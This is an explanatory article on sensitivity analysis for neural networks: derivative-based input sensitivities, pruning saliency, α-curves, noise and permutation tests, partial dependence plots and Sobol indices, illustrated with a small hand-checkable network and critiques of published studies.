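# Sensitivity Analysis of Neural Networks: Input Perturbation, Pruning and Network Diagrams

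## What sensitivity analysis asks of a trained network

Sensitivity analysis is the study of how a model's output depends on what goes into it. Engineers, economists and environmental scientists apply it to computer models. Scholbeck, Moosbauer and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Gap Between Machine Learning and Sensitivity Analysis*, trace it to the statistical design of experiments, and to the 1970s and 1980s, when researchers first had the computing power to run a model many times. For a trained neural network, it means changing an input, a unit or a weight and measuring how much the network's output or error changes.

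*Sensitivity Analysis for Neural Networks* (Yeung, Cloete and colleagues, 2010) dates sensitivity analysis to the 1960s, when Bernard Widrow worked out how often a network would misclassify if imprecise hardware or noisy input disturbed its weights. Widrow was concerned with reliability, but from the late 1980s researchers used the same operation to find out what a network had learned and which parts of it they could remove.

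### How a multilayer perceptron computes and learns

Most of that work dealt with the multilayer perceptron, a network whose units stand in layers. The input layer holds the data, for instance a patient's age and blood pressure. Each unit in the next layer multiplies every one of those numbers by a weight, adds up the products together with a constant, the bias, and passes the sum through a fixed curve, the activation function. The result travels on to the following layer, and the last layer gives the network's output. In symbols, unit j computes

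sⱼ = Σᵢ wⱼᵢ hᵢ + cⱼ and then hⱼ = f(sⱼ),

where the hᵢ are the outputs of the layer below, wⱼᵢ is the weight on the connection from unit i to unit j, and cⱼ is the bias. A positive weight pushes the receiving unit up when the sending unit is active, and a negative weight pushes it down. The function f is usually S-shaped: the logistic curve, which runs from 0 to 1, or the hyperbolic tangent (tanh), which runs from −1 to 1. The bend matters, because a stack of layers without it would amount to a single weighted sum. Units between the inputs and the outputs are hidden units. The data fix what goes in and what should come out, and leave open what a hidden unit should compute.

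Training sets the weights. One needs a collection of cases with known right answers and a number for how wrong the network is on them. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986), in *Learning representations by back-propagating errors*, used half the sum of the squared differences between the actual outputs y and the desired outputs d:

E = ½ Σ (y − d)²,

summed over all cases and all output units. The gradient of E is the list of its derivatives, one per weight, and each derivative is the rate at which the error rises as that weight rises. Gradient descent moves every weight a little way against its derivative and repeats.

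Back-propagation is the procedure that computes these derivatives cheaply. It runs forward through the network once to get the outputs, then backward once, applying the chain rule of calculus layer by layer. The smallest possible case shows all of it. Take one input x = 1, a weight w = 0.5 into one hidden tanh unit, a weight v = 2 from there to the output, and no biases. Going forward, the hidden unit gives tanh(0.5) = 0.462 and the output is 0.924. Suppose the right answer was 1.5. Going backward:

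1. The error changes with the output at the rate y − d = −0.576.
2. It changes with v at that rate times the hidden unit's output: −0.576 × 0.462 = −0.266.
3. It changes with the hidden unit's output at −0.576 × v = −1.152.
4. The slope of tanh at this point is 1 − 0.462² = 0.786, so the error changes with the hidden unit's weighted sum at −1.152 × 0.786 = −0.906.
5. It changes with w at −0.906 × x = −0.906.

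Both weights should go up, and w has the larger effect on the error. In a larger network, a hidden unit feeds several units above it, so its derivative is the sum of the contributions that come back along those connections. Training needs nothing beyond step 5, but one more multiplication, −0.906 × w = −0.453, gives the derivative of the error with respect to the input x. Leaving out the error term from the start gives the derivative of the output instead. Anyone who could train a network in 1986 therefore already had the method needed for sensitivity analysis.

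### The black-box complaint

Some early networks were small enough that one could see how they worked by looking at their weights. Rumelhart and colleagues trained one with six binary inputs and two hidden units to detect whether a pattern was symmetrical about its middle. After 1,425 sweeps through the 64 possible patterns, the weights from mirror-image inputs into each hidden unit had equal size and opposite sign, so the contributions from a symmetrical pattern cancelled and left both hidden units off. Within each half of the pattern, the weights were in the ratio 1:2:4, so each of the eight possible half-patterns had its own sum, which only its mirror image could cancel.

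Mozer and Smolensky, in *Skeletonization*, complained that the inside of a network looks like "a big pile of goo", its organisation hidden by the number of units and connections. This became a standard complaint. Baron (1994), in *Knowledge Extraction From Neural Networks*, described networks as black boxes whose decisions nobody could explain, and Benítez, Castro and Requena (1997), in *Are artificial neural networks black boxes?*, counted this among the major criticisms of neural networks. Nord and Jacobsson (1998), in *A novel method for examination of the variable contribution*, complained more specifically that there was no simple way to tell how much each input variable contributed to the model. People could inspect every weight, but they lacked a way to work out from thousands of weights which inputs mattered.

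Mozer and Smolensky gave four reasons not to judge a unit's importance by the size of its weights. A unit's large outgoing weights may cancel one another. They may feed units that are already close to their maximum or minimum and hardly respond. The units they feed may themselves have only small outgoing weights. And a unit whose activity is nearly constant does no more than a bias would, whatever its weights. Their alternative was to remove the unit and measure how much worse the network performs. All sensitivity analysis methods similarly change one thing and measure the effect.

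### What to change, by how much, and what to measure

Anyone running a sensitivity test has to choose what to change. Changing an input shows which parts of the data the network relies on. Changing a hidden unit helps show how computation is divided among the units, and changing a single weight helps show which connections could be removed.

The change can also vary in size. An infinitesimal change gives a derivative, the rate of change at the current value. A finite change might add noise to an input. A third option is to set the value to zero. This removes a weight or hidden unit, since nothing then passes along the connection, but for an input, zero may be just another value, such as a temperature of zero degrees.

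The last choice is whether to measure the sensitivity of the output or of the error. Output sensitivity can be computed for any data, whereas error sensitivity requires known correct answers. Engelbrecht (1999), in *Sensitivity Analysis of Multilayer Neural Networks*, compared the two for pruning, the deletion of parts of a network. He judged them conceptually the same, but the output version simpler and less dependent on approximations, and his own pruning method uses it. The calculations are nearly the same, but the results can differ sharply. For one output and squared error, the derivative of the error is the derivative of the output multiplied by y − d, the output minus the correct answer. Where the network is exactly right, that product is zero, even if the output is highly sensitive to small changes.

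Most later methods combine these choices. Skeletonization estimates how much the error rises when a whole unit is switched off, and Optimal Brain Damage does the same for single weights. The simplest saliency maps take the derivative of one output with respect to every pixel of an image. Scholbeck and colleagues argue that practically all methods for interpreting machine-learning models are forms of sensitivity analysis under other names. Other surveys use the term more narrowly, for one technique among several.

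### Estimating the effect from derivatives

Researchers estimated the effect of deleting each part of a network because deleting each part in turn and measuring the effect took too much computation. Mozer and Smolensky calculated that one round of such tests would take on the order of n × p runs of the network, for n units and p training patterns. The digit-recognition network in Le Cun, Denker and Solla's *Optimal Brain Damage* had 2,578 free parameters and about 9,300 training examples, so deleting every parameter once would have taken some 24 million runs. Back-propagation gives all the first derivatives with one forward and one backward pass per example.

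The bridge from derivatives to the effect of an actual change is the Taylor expansion, which rebuilds a function near a point from its derivatives at that point. If the weights w change by small amounts δw, the error changes by

δE = Σᵢ gᵢ δwᵢ + ½ Σᵢⱼ Hᵢⱼ δwᵢ δwⱼ + smaller terms.

Here gᵢ is the derivative of the error with respect to weight i, an entry of the gradient, and Hᵢⱼ is the second derivative with respect to weights i and j. The formula adds the slope times the step for each weight, plus half the curvature times both steps for every pair of weights. The "smaller terms" contain third and higher powers of the step. Every derivative-based method truncates this expansion. A first-order method keeps only the slopes and treats the error as linear, while a second-order method also keeps the curvature and treats the error as quadratic. The same expansion holds for the output in place of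 the error and for inputs in place of weights.

The three-unit chain from the worked example illustrates the effect of the cut. The derivative of its error with respect to w was −0.906, and the second derivative is 3.311.

| Change in w | First-order estimate | Second-order estimate | Actual rise in error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 to 0.45 | 0.0453 | 0.0494 | 0.0495 |
| 0.50 to 0 | 0.4528 | 0.8667 | 0.9592 |

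Both estimates are adequate for the small step. For deletion, the first-order estimate underestimates the damage by more than half, and the second-order estimate by about a tenth, because deletion is a large step and the expansion is guaranteed to be accurate only for small ones.

Curvature also matters because training ideally stops at a minimum of the error, where the gradient is zero. Changing a weight there can still increase the error, but the first-order term of the expansion is zero, so any estimate of the increase must come from the second-order term.

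The full table of second derivatives, called the Hessian, is difficult to use because it has an entry for every pair of weights, or about 6.5 million entries for the digit network. The diagonal entries Hᵢᵢ describe the effect of changing one weight alone. The off-diagonal entries describe how the effect of changing one weight depends on changes to another, so a method that ignores them assumes that the effects of separate deletions add up.

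Derivatives can also fail for a reason unrelated to training. An S-shaped curve is steep in the middle and flat at both ends. A unit on the flat part is saturated, meaning that its output hardly changes with its input and its derivative is close to zero. Suppose the weight into the hidden unit of the chain were 3. With an input of 1, the unit would output tanh(3) = 0.995, and the slope of tanh there is 0.0099. Moving the input to 0 would reduce the output to 0, but the first-order estimate of that drop is only 3 × 0.0099, or 0.03. The derivative is accurate for small changes in the input, but it is almost useless as a measure of how much the input contributes.

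Engelbrecht reports that Fu and Chen, in 1993, recommended keeping units close to 0 or 1, where their derivatives are low, because this makes a network less sensitive to disturbances in its input. They considered this lower sensitivity a condition of good performance on new data. So a low derivative may mean that an input is irrelevant, or that the network responds to it so strongly that its units are already close to 0 or 1.

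### One data point or a whole dataset

A derivative gives the slope of a function at one point, so the result for a single data point is called a local sensitivity. If the function is curved, the slope can be steep for one patient and nearly flat for the next. A global analysis describes the network's behaviour over a whole dataset or the whole range of possible inputs.

The easiest way to measure an input's global effect is to compute its local effect everywhere and summarise the results. *NeuralSens* (Pizarroso, Portela and Muñoz, 2020), a software package for multilayer perceptrons, computes the derivative of each output with respect to each input at every sample, then summarises these derivatives with statistics such as the mean. The choice of statistic matters because ranking by the maximum instead of the average can put an input with a huge effect on a few samples above one with a moderate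 effect everywhere.

Specialists in sensitivity analysis usually use "global" in a stricter sense. Scholbeck and colleagues reserve the word for analyses that vary the inputs together, as random quantities, and so can detect effects that appear only in combination. One such measure, the Sobol index, is the share of the output's variance due to an input or to a group of inputs acting jointly. No agreed definition covers all global methods, and *A Review of Global Sensitivity Analysis Methods* (2024) warns that they can rank the parameters of the same model differently. This doesn't necessarily mean that one of the methods is wrong, because "importance" has no fixed meaning until someone specifies the change, its size and the data.

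### Two meanings of "saliency"

The word "saliency" has two meanings in work on neural networks. Le Cun and colleagues defined the saliency of a parameter, such as a weight, as the change in error over a training set caused by deleting it. In later work on image classifiers, saliency is a score for each pixel of one picture, relating that input to the network's output, and the scores are usually drawn as a heat map. *Salience Maps* (Bau, 2024) treats "sensitivity analysis" and "salience mapping" as two names for the same thing. The safest terms are "weight saliency" for the older meaning and "saliency map" for the newer one.

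### A network small enough to check by hand

Differences between methods are easiest to see on a network whose every number fits on one line:

y = tanh(2a + b) − tanh(2a − b)

This is a multilayer perceptron with two inputs, a and b, two hidden tanh units, and one output that simply adds up what it receives. All biases are zero. Its six weights are round numbers, set by hand in place of training:

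| Hidden unit | Weight from a | Weight from b | Weight to the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | −1 | −1 |

At (a, b) = (0, 0), both hidden units receive 0 and give 0, so the output is 0. At (0.5, 1), hidden unit 1 receives 2 × 0.5 + 1 = 2 and gives tanh(2) = 0.964. Hidden unit 2 receives 2 × 0.5 − 1 = 0 and gives 0, so the output is 0.964.

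## Derivatives of the output with respect to each input

An input sensitivity is the derivative of an output with respect to one input at a given data point, with the other inputs held fixed. The partial-derivatives (PaD) method, which NeuralSens uses, ranks the inputs by some average of these derivatives over a dataset.

### The chain rule, layer by layer

Back-propagation gives these derivatives if one leaves out the error term and carries the calculation on to the inputs. For a network with one hidden layer and an output that simply adds up what it receives, the result is

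∂y/∂xᵢ = Σⱼ vⱼ f′(sⱼ) wⱼᵢ,

where vⱼ is the weight from hidden unit j to the output and f′(sⱼ) is the slope of the activation function at that unit's weighted sum. Each term belongs to one path from the input to the output and multiplies everything on that path. The weights are the same for every case, but the slopes f′(sⱼ) change with the data, and this is why the sensitivity does too.

Deeper networks have too many paths to list, so one writes the same calculation with matrices. Let W₁ hold the weights into the first hidden layer, with a row for each receiving unit and a column for each sending unit, and let D₁ hold that layer's slopes on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. With two hidden layers and an output layer,

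J = D₃ W₃ D₂ W₂ D₁ W₁.

Each further layer adds one D and one W to the product. The result, J, is the Jacobian, a table with a row for each output and a column for each input. NeuralSens computes this product (with rows and columns exchanged), which takes as many matrix multiplications as running the network. The article by Pizarroso and colleagues describing the package gives the slope of tanh(z) as 1 − tanh(z), but the correct expression is 1 − tanh²(z), so the article's slopes are worth checking before copying its formulas.

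For the example network, y = tanh(2a + b) − tanh(2a − b), the calculation at (0.5, 1) runs as follows:

1. The hidden units receive 2 and 0, so their slopes are 1 − tanh²(2) = 0.071 and 1 − tanh²(0) = 1.
2. Multiplying by the weights to the output, 1 and −1, gives 0.071 and −1.
3. Input a has a weight of 2 into both units, so its sensitivity is 0.071 × 2 − 1 × 2 = −1.86.
4. Input b has weights of 1 and −1, so its sensitivity is 0.071 × 1 + 1 × 1 = 1.07.

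Raising a from 0.5 to 0.6 lowers the output by 0.186, from 0.964 to 0.778. At (0, 0), both hidden units have a slope of 1, so the two paths from a cancel and the output's sensitivity to a is 0, while the paths from b add up to 2. Input a would therefore appear useless in a ranking made at (0, 0), even though it ranks above b at the first point.

### Summarising the slopes over a dataset

Pizarroso and colleagues calculate the slope of an output with respect to an input for each case, then summarise the slopes by their mean, standard deviation and root mean square. They use the root mean square to measure the input's importance and call it the mean squared sensitivity, although it includes a root. The square of this measure equals the squared mean plus the squared standard deviation, so the three summaries are not independent.

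They interpret the mean and standard deviation together. If both are near zero, the output doesn't depend on the input. If only the standard deviation is near zero, the relation is linear. If the standard deviation is clearly above zero, the relation is non-linear, whatever the mean. They give no threshold for "near zero" and describe finding one as difficult.

They tried this on simulated data, with y = x₁² − 0.5x₂ plus a little noise, and a third input x₃ that had nothing to do with y. A network with ten hidden units gave these results:

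| Input | Mean slope | Standard deviation | Root mean square |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | −0.005 | 1.945 | 1.945 |
| x₂ | −0.486 | 0.067 | 0.490 |
| x₃ | −0.003 | 0.030 | 0.030 |

By the mean alone, x₁ looks as irrelevant as x₃, although it has the largest effect of the three. Its slope is 2x₁, which is negative for half the cases and positive for the other half. The example network behaves in the same way over the nine points with a and b in {−1, 0, 1}:

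| Points (a, b) | Sensitivity to a | Sensitivity to b |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 2.00 |
| (0, 1) and (0, −1) | 0 | 0.84 |
| (1, 0) and (−1, 0) | 0 | 0.14 |
| (1, 1) and (−1, −1) | −0.82 | 0.43 |
| (1, −1) and (−1, 1) | 0.82 | 0.43 |

The derivative of the output with respect to input a has a mean of 0 and a root mean square of 0.55. For input b, the mean is 0.63 and the root mean square is 0.83. An input with a mean derivative of zero can still be relevant, because increasing it may raise the output as often as it lowers it.

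Pizarroso and colleagues trained a network to predict daily electricity demand in Madrid from the temperature and the type of day. The derivative of predicted demand with respect to temperature was negative in winter, when colder days meant more heating, and positive in summer, when hotter days meant more air conditioning. They plotted this derivative against the date, which is more informative here than any single average.

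A mean can mislead even when it isn't zero. In a preliminary version of the article, Pizarroso and colleagues analysed a network that identifies three species of iris from the sizes of their petals and sepals. The mean slope for the species *versicolor* with respect to petal length was −0.10, and they concluded that shorter petals make *versicolor* more probable. But *versicolor* petals are longer than those of *setosa* and shorter than those of *virginica*, so shortening the petals makes *versicolor* more likely only for flowers with long petals, like those of *virginica*. The standard deviation was 0.18, larger than the mean in magnitude, so they should have been wary of relying on the mean alone.

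The standard deviation can also be misread, because it doesn't distinguish a non-linear effect from an interaction between inputs. If y = x₁x₂, the output is linear in x₁ for any fixed x₂, but the slope is x₂, so it varies from case to case. The rule would wrongly classify x₁ as non-linear.

### From comparing networks to testing inputs

An early source of the method is Dimopoulos, Bourret and Lek (1995), *Use of some sensitivity criteria for choosing networks with good generalization ability*. They argued that a network's performance on new data is related to how strongly its output reacts to small changes in the input, and they wanted criteria for choosing among networks rather than for ranking inputs. In 1999, Dimopoulos and other colleagues used networks to relate the lead content of grasses in Athens to fixed features of the city around them, and this time they used the derivatives to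 study the inputs.

Ranking the inputs does not show whether the lowest-ranked one has any effect. Even for an irrelevant input, the slope of a trained network is almost never exactly zero, because training fits some of the noise. In the simulation above, x₃ had no effect on y, but its root mean square slope was still 0.030. To interpret such a value, one needs to know how large it could be by chance for an input with no effect.

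White and Racine (2001), in *Statistical Inference, the Bootstrap, and Neural-Network Modeling with Application to Foreign Exchange*, turned this into a statistical test. If an input is irrelevant, the true slope is zero everywhere, so the mean of its square is also zero. Squaring prevents positive and negative slopes from cancelling as they did in the plain mean. To judge whether an estimate is too large to be due to chance, they used resampling. The bootstrap, the best-known resampling technique, repeats the estimate on many artificial datasets drawn from the real one and measures how much it varies.

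White and Racine proposed tests for single inputs and for groups of inputs. A group test can check, for example, whether a network could ignore all past values of an exchange rate. In a small simulation, the tests had reasonable level and power, that is, they seldom flagged irrelevant inputs and often enough detected relevant ones. White and Racine then used them to look for predictable patterns in exchange rates. Such a test checks whether an effect exists, and with enough data it will detect even a negligible one, so it doesn't replace the ranking.

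### Units of measurement and flat regions

A derivative is a change in output per unit of input, so it depends on the input's unit. Rebuilding a network to take a distance in metres instead of kilometres makes the derivative a thousand times smaller, although the predictions stay the same. Pizarroso and colleagues recommend the usual remedy of normalising the inputs first, for instance by dividing each by its standard deviation. The derivative then measures the change in output per standard deviation of that input.

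When inputs are normalised, their derivatives depend on the range chosen for each input rather than on its unit. *NNVA* (Hazarika, Li and colleagues, 2019) uses a neural network as a fast substitute for a yeast cell simulation that takes hours per run on a supercomputing cluster, to study how sensitive the simulated protein concentrations are to the simulation's 35 parameters. Biologists set a plausible range for each parameter, and *NNVA* rescales every range to run from −1 to 1. Doubling the width of a parameter's range therefore doubles its derivative. This is reasonable if the ranges reflect what is known about the cell, but it makes the ranking of parameters depend partly on the biologists' judgement.

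Saturation is harder to correct for. In the example network at (1.5, 0), both hidden units are saturated and the sensitivity to b is only 0.02, although raising b from 0 to 3 raises the output by 1.00. Averaging over a dataset helps only if enough cases lie where the curves are steep.

Classifiers are prone to this because training pushes their outputs towards 0 or 1. In the iris network, the root mean square slope for petal length was 0.12 for *setosa* and 0.35 for *virginica*, although *setosa* has clearly smaller petals, while *virginica* and *versicolor* are hard to tell apart. The slope is largest near the boundary between species, and most flowers are probably so far from the boundary between *setosa* and the others that a slightly longer petal makes no difference to the answer.

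### Inputs that matter in only a few cases

An input may have almost no effect on most cases and a large effect on a few. The root mean square gives large slopes extra weight, but a small enough group still disappears in it. Pizarroso, Alfaya and colleagues (2023), in *Metric Tools for Sensitivity Analysis with Applications to Neural Networks*, proposed to compute a whole family of averages:

M(α) = ((|s₁|^α + |s₂|^α + … + |s_N|^α) / N)^(1/α).

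At α = 1, M(α) is the mean absolute slope, and at α = 2 it is the root mean square slope. As α grows, the largest slopes count for more, and at α = ∞, M(α) equals the largest absolute slope. Plotting M(α) against α gives the input's α-curve, which never falls as α increases.

The family comes from a worst-case calculation. Suppose one changes an input by a different small amount in every case, and looks for the pattern of changes that disturbs the outputs most for its size. The answer depends on what "size" means:

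- If the only limit is on the largest single change, and one adds up the effects on the outputs, the best pattern changes every case by the full amount. The answer is proportional to M(1).
- If the limit is on the sum of the squared changes, and one still adds up the effects, the answer is proportional to M(2).
- If one measures the effects by their sum of squares too, it is best to spend the whole change on the steepest case. The answer is the maximum slope.

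In general, if one measures the changes with a p-norm (the p-th root of the sum of p-th powers) and the effects with a q-norm, then α = pq/(p − q) when p is larger than q, and α = ∞ otherwise. The theorem gives every average in the family a meaning, but which one to use depends on whether the user cares about typical cases or extreme ones.

For the example network over the nine points, the curve for a rises from 0.36 at α = 1 through 0.55 to a maximum of 0.82, and the curve for b rises from 0.63 through 0.83 to 2.00. The curve for b is higher than the curve for a at every α.

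Pizarroso and colleagues interpret a level curve as a linear relation and a late, steep rise as a sign that the input matters a great deal in a small region. They acknowledge that a rise can come from either the input's own non-linearity or its interaction with other inputs, and that the curve does not show which. A level curve is less conclusive than they suggest, because the calculation drops the signs of the slopes. If the dataset contained only the four corner points of the example, the slope for a would be 0.82 or −0.82 at every point, so its α-curve would be level even though the effect of a reverses from one corner to the next.

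Their main demonstration used a formula in place of a trained network, y = x₁² + 2x₂ + 0.1∛x₃, with 50,000 random cases and several other inputs that had no effect. The usual summaries of the slopes indicated that x₃ was nearly irrelevant. So did two popular alternatives: SHAP, which calculates each input's average contribution over combinations of inputs, and permutation, which shuffles one input's values and measures the change in error. The α-curve for x₃ started low, rose quickly beyond α = 4 and ended above the one for x₂. They concluded that changes in x₃ near zero cause large changes in the output, and that the other methods had not detected this.

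This is a poor test case because the slope of a cube root is infinite at zero, while the theorem behind the curves assumes a smooth function. The largest slope in the data therefore depends on how close to zero the nearest case falls. It would typically be about 2 with 500 cases and about 40 with 50,000. For α of 1.5 or more, M(α) does not converge as the sample grows. The changes in the output are also small. Moving x₃ from −0.01 to 0.01, across the steep region, changes y by 0.043, and the same step in x₂ changes it by 0.040. Over the range from −2 to 2, x₃ changes y by 0.25 and x₂ changes it by 8, so for most purposes the methods that rated x₃ as unimportant were right.

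The experiments on real data are more useful, though harder to check. For a network with five hidden units trained on California house prices from the 1990 census, the average slopes were largest for longitude and latitude. Latitude had the second-largest average slope but the largest maximum, which might be because a short move north or south in some places leads from an expensive neighbourhood to a cheap one. In records of 442 diabetes patients, body mass index ranked first at every α, while blood pressure rose from fifth to second.

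The journal version, *Metric tools for sensitivity analysis with applications to neural networks* (Pizarroso, Alfaya and colleagues, 2025), uses voice recordings from 42 people with early Parkinson's disease instead of the diabetes data. The network predicted a disease severity score. The patient's sex had the highest average slope, but by α = 4 two measures of irregular pitch had overtaken it. Pizarroso and colleagues suggest that these measures matter most for patients with particular subtypes of the disease.

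That is a reasonable hypothesis to follow up, but with only 42 people, the steep cases could all be recordings of one or two patients. The slope for sex is also odd, because it describes the effect of moving the input slightly away from one of its two possible values, to a value no patient has. The authors mainly judged the rankings by whether they agreed with medical studies or with common sense about house prices. Such agreement can show that a ranking is plausible, but not that the network uses its inputs that way, since a network may have learned something implausible.

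It is safer to use the curves as a check before deleting an input. If even the maximum slope is tiny, the input has little effect anywhere near the data, unless saturation is keeping the slopes small. If the curve rises steeply, the analyst should look at the cases responsible.

### Does a network that predicts well have the right slopes?

Pizarroso and colleagues claim in *NeuralSens* that networks that predict precisely enough will have the same derivatives, regardless of their structure and training conditions. This would be a large advantage over scores computed from the weights, which can differ between two networks that produce identical outputs.

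They tested it on the simulated data with x₁, x₂ and x₃. They trained 50 networks with different random starting weights for each size (1, 10 and 20 hidden units) and compared the lowest and highest values of each summary. When the network had enough hidden units to fit the data, the difference was negligible relative to the values.

The result holds for averages, on one smooth function with unrelated inputs and little noise. Individual slopes were less accurate even there. The true slope for x₂ is −0.5 everywhere, and the average estimate is −0.486, but the article's estimates for the first two cases are −0.45 and −0.35. The second is off by almost a third, although the article presents the network as a good fit.

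A function can stay very close to another and still be much steeper in places, so similar predictions do not guarantee similar derivatives. Suppose another hidden unit adds the term 0.01 tanh(200a) to the example network's output. No prediction changes by more than 0.01, but the slope with respect to a at a = 0 rises by 200 × 0.01 = 2. Three of the nine points have a = 0, so the root mean square slope for a rises from 0.55 to 1.28 and overtakes that for b, which stays at 0.83. The example is contrived, since training seldom produces weights of 200 from small starting values, but milder versions are likely whenever a large network fits the noise in its training data.

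Correlated inputs can make the derivatives unreliable even if the model fits the data perfectly. Suppose x₁ and x₂ are equal in every case of the dataset. Then the models 2x₁, x₁ + x₂ and 2x₂ give the same predictions on that dataset, but their slopes are (2, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 2). A partial derivative describes what happens when one input changes without the other, and the data contain no information about that. The Parkinson's study reduced this problem by keeping only one measure from each of two groups of closely related voice measurements.

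The diabetes study kept both total cholesterol and LDL cholesterol, which is part of the total, as inputs. The network's average slope for total cholesterol was negative, which seemed to imply that more cholesterol meant milder disease, and the authors found this counter-intuitive. But the slope measures how the output changes when total cholesterol rises and LDL stays the same, which is much rarer than a general rise in cholesterol.

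Training several networks and comparing their slopes, as Pizarroso and colleagues did, is a sensible precaution against chance differences between training runs, but it offers less protection when inputs are correlated. Many training procedures penalise large weights, and when two inputs are equal, such a penalty favours splitting the weight evenly between them, as in x₁ + x₂. All the networks may then have slopes of (1, 1) because of the penalty.

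## Changing inputs by finite amounts

In the example network, y = tanh(2a + b) − tanh(2a − b), the sensitivity to a at (0.5, 1) is −1.86. This correctly predicted the effect of raising a by 0.1, but raising a by 1 changes the output by −0.93, half the predicted amount, because the second hidden unit saturates. Finding the effect of a large change requires running the network again with the changed input.

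### Adding noise to one input

The simplest procedure disturbs one input at random:

1. Run the trained network on the dataset and record its mean squared error.
2. Add random noise to one input in every case, leave the other inputs alone, and run the network again.
3. Record the rise in error, and average it over several draws of the noise.
4. Restore the input and go on to the next one.

In 1999, Scardi and Harding used this approach in *Developing an empirical model of phytoplankton primary production*. They had trained two networks to estimate how much organic matter plankton produce in Chesapeake Bay. One had three inputs and the other twelve, and each had five hidden units. Both outperformed the conventional formulas, but only the larger network was truly accurate.

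The result depends on the size of the noise. We can test the example network on the nine points with a and b in {−1, 0, 1}, treating its own outputs as the correct answers so that its error starts at zero. Noise that moves an input up or down by 0.1 raises the mean squared error by 0.0033 for a and 0.0069 for b. Noise that moves it by 1 raises the error by 0.75 for a and 0.69 for b, which reverses the ranking.

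Small noise reveals little that the derivatives don't already show, since the error rises by roughly the noise variance times the mean squared derivative. Large noise reveals effects that the derivatives miss, but it moves some inputs to 2 or −2, twice as far from zero as any value in the data. It is sensible to scale the noise to each input's spread and to try more than one size.

### Sweeping one input across its range

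Sovan Lek and colleagues developed a procedure in the mid-1990s that produces curves instead of a score. Marcus Beck, who programmed it for the statistical language R, explains it in his blog post *Sensitivity analysis for neural networks*:

1. Choose one input and divide its range in the data into equal steps (100 by default in Beck's function).
2. Set every other input to its minimum and run the network at each step.
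3. Do the same with the other inputs at their 20th, 40th, 60th and 80th percentiles, and at their maximum.
4. Plot the output against the chosen input, with one line for each setting of the others.

Parallel lines mean that the chosen input has the same effect at each of these settings. Lines of different shapes indicate an interaction. For input a of the example network, the profiles are the first three rows of this table:

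| | a = −1 | a = 0 | a = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| b = 1 | 0.23 | 1.52 | 0.23 |
| b = 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| b = −1 | −0.23 | −1.52 | −0.23 |
| Average | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The output has a peak at a = 0 when b is 1 and a trough there when b is −1. These cancel, so the average is flat. Anyone who looked only at the last row would wrongly conclude that the output does not depend on a.

The average curve is known as a partial dependence plot. Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, credit it to Jerome Friedman in 2001 and define it as

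PDⱼ(x) = (1/N) Σᵢ f(case i with input j set to x),

where f is the network and N the number of cases. Every case keeps its own values for the other inputs while input j moves through its range. Plotting the N curves separately, without averaging them, gives individual conditional expectation (ICE) plots, which would reveal the peak and the trough.

ICE plots also take the values of the other inputs from real cases, whereas Lek's procedure sets them all to the same percentile. In a network with eight inputs, the top line of a Lek profile describes a case in which seven inputs are at their maximum together. The data may contain no such case, and none of the lines covers a case in which one of those seven inputs is high and another is low.

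The R package described in Beck's *NeuralNetTools* has a variant that deals with part of this problem. It groups similar cases into clusters and holds the other inputs at each cluster's averages, which are usually closer to real cases than a row of maxima. But the sweep still covers the chosen input's full range, including values that no case in the cluster has.

### Shuffling one input

Permutation importance measures how much a network's error rises when one shuffles a single input's values across the dataset, so that each patient receives another patient's age, for instance. The rise is averaged over several shuffles. Leo Breiman introduced the method in 2001 for random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees, but it works for any model. Unlike adding noise, shuffling requires no choice of amplitude and keeps every value within the input's observed range.

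In the example network, shuffling a raises the mean squared error by 0.49 on average, and shuffling b raises it by 1.08. The increase for a is well above zero even though its partial dependence plot is flat, because squared errors cannot cancel.

In *An approach for determining relative input parameter importance and significance*, Kemp, Zaradic and Hansen (2007) proposed a similar method for neural networks used in ecology, randomising each input in turn. They tested it on simulated data with linear, non-linear and collinear relationships, where they knew how much each input mattered. The method ranked the inputs correctly on every dataset and did at least as well as a score computed from the connection weights.

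### Dividing up the variance

Sobol's indices divide the variance of the output among the inputs and their combinations. The first-order index of input i is

Sᵢ = Var(E[y | xᵢ]) / Var(y).

To calculate it, fix xᵢ, average the output over all the other inputs, and measure how much this average varies as xᵢ changes. The total index is

S_Tᵢ = 1 − Var(E[y | x₋ᵢ]) / Var(y),

where x₋ᵢ stands for all inputs except xᵢ. The subtracted term is the share of the variance that the other inputs explain without xᵢ. What remains is every effect in which xᵢ takes part, alone or in combination.

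The nine outputs in the table above have a variance of 0.540. Averaging over a gives −0.66, 0 and 0.66 for the three values of b. These averages have a variance of 0.293, so the first-order index of b is 0.293 / 0.540 = 0.54. Averaging over b gives 0 for every value of a, so the first-order index of a is 0. The total indices are 1 − 0.54 = 0.46 for a and 1 − 0 = 1 for b. Input a affects the output only through its interaction with b, which accounts for 46% of the variance. The total indices add up to more than 1 because both include this interaction.

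When inputs are independent, the average in the first-order index is the partial dependence curve, so the curve is flat exactly when the first-order index is zero. Permutation importance corresponds to the total index. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues, 2026) proves that for squared error and a model that predicts perfectly, the permutation score is twice the total index before division by Var(y). The factor of two arises because the expected squared difference between two independent draws from the same distribution is twice its variance. For b, this gives 2 × 0.540 × 1 = 1.08, which matches the result of the shuffle.

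Analysts estimate the indices of a real network from random samples. The usual scheme runs the model k + 2 times per sample point for k inputs, so the number of runs grows with the number of inputs and the precision required.

Sysoev, Ciurlia and colleagues (2019), in *Sensitivity Analysis of Neural Network Models*, compared Sobol indices with two measures that need less computation, using a network with 15 inputs and three hidden units. One was Garson's algorithm, which uses only the weights. The other was their own and relies on the mean value theorem, which guarantees a point on the line between two cases where the derivatives account exactly for the change in output. (In the example network, raising a from 0.5 to 1.5 changes y by −0.93, which is the slope at about a = 0.96.) They computed the derivatives at such a point for each pair of successive cases and took the median for each input.

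All three methods ranked the same three inputs highest, in the same order. This was an easy test, since those inputs accounted for 86% of the Sobol total. The methods disagreed on lower-ranked inputs. Garson's algorithm gave the fourth input 6% of the total importance, while the Sobol indices gave it 0.02%.

### Combinations that do not occur in the data

All these procedures can change one input independently of the others. If inputs are correlated, this creates combinations that do not occur in reality. In Hooker and Mentch's example, a model's inputs include sex and pregnancy, and shuffling pregnancy produces as many pregnant men as pregnant women. Training does little to determine a network's output for such cases.

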